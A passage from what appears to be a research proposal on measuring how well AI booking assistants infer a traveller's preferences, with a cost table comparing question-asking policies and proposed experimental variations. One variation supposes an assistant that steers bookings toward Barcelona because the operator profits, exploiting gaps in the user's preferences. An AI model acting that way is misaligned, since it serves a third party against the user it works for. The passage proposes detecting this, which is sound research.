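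2. The assistant sees only some of these comparisons. It therefore faces questions that her statements settle, questions she could answer but hasn't, and questions on which she has no preference.
3. Trips sell out, and the assistant must book, ask her or apply a default she has approved. Each question reduces her payment or takes up her time.
4. A week later, she reviews the bookings and the preferences that the assistant has stored about her. She marks the entries that are not hers and the decisions on which she would have wanted a question.

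Suppose an assistant has ten booking decisions to make for a user. Her statements settle six, she has an unstated preference on two, and she has no preference on the other two. Each question costs her the equivalent of €5, and each booking against her preferences costs her €100. If the assistant doesn't ask, it has an even chance of guessing an unstated preference correctly. We assume it makes no mistakes on the six settled decisions.

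| Policy | Questions | Expected cost | Expected false preferences stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask, and store every booking as a preference | 0 | €100 | 3 |
| Ask every time | 10 | €50 | 0 |
| Ask only when her statements leave the choice open | 4 | €20 | 0 |

The third policy needs the skill that the benchmarks test, since the assistant has to know which choices are open. It can't tell in advance whether she has an unstated preference about an open choice, but at these costs, asking is worthwhile if the chance that she does is above 10%. The stored preferences should have a separate score because a false entry can affect later bookings even if she was happy with this one.

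Two variations would test the disputed steps. Giving half of the assistants a reliable solver would show how much of their failure comes from errors in computation. Telling some of them that the operator earns more from Barcelona would show whether they exploit gaps in her preferences. An assistant that recognises an open choice but books Barcelona more often when told this can reason about her preferences but is serving the operator.

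People may come to like whatever trip they receive, which could bias the review, so some participants should compare the booked trip with an alternative before they learn which one the assistant chose. An ethical experiment would also have to keep the stakes low, and an assistant that behaves well with a €200 booking may not behave well with someone's savings.

Researchers could then run the same models on the existing benchmarks and check whether higher preference-reasoning scores predict fewer unwanted bookings and false entries. They should compare models of similar general ability, since a stronger model might do better on both for unrelated reasons. If the scores still predicted the results, developers would have reason to treat them as evidence about how an assistant will serve its user.
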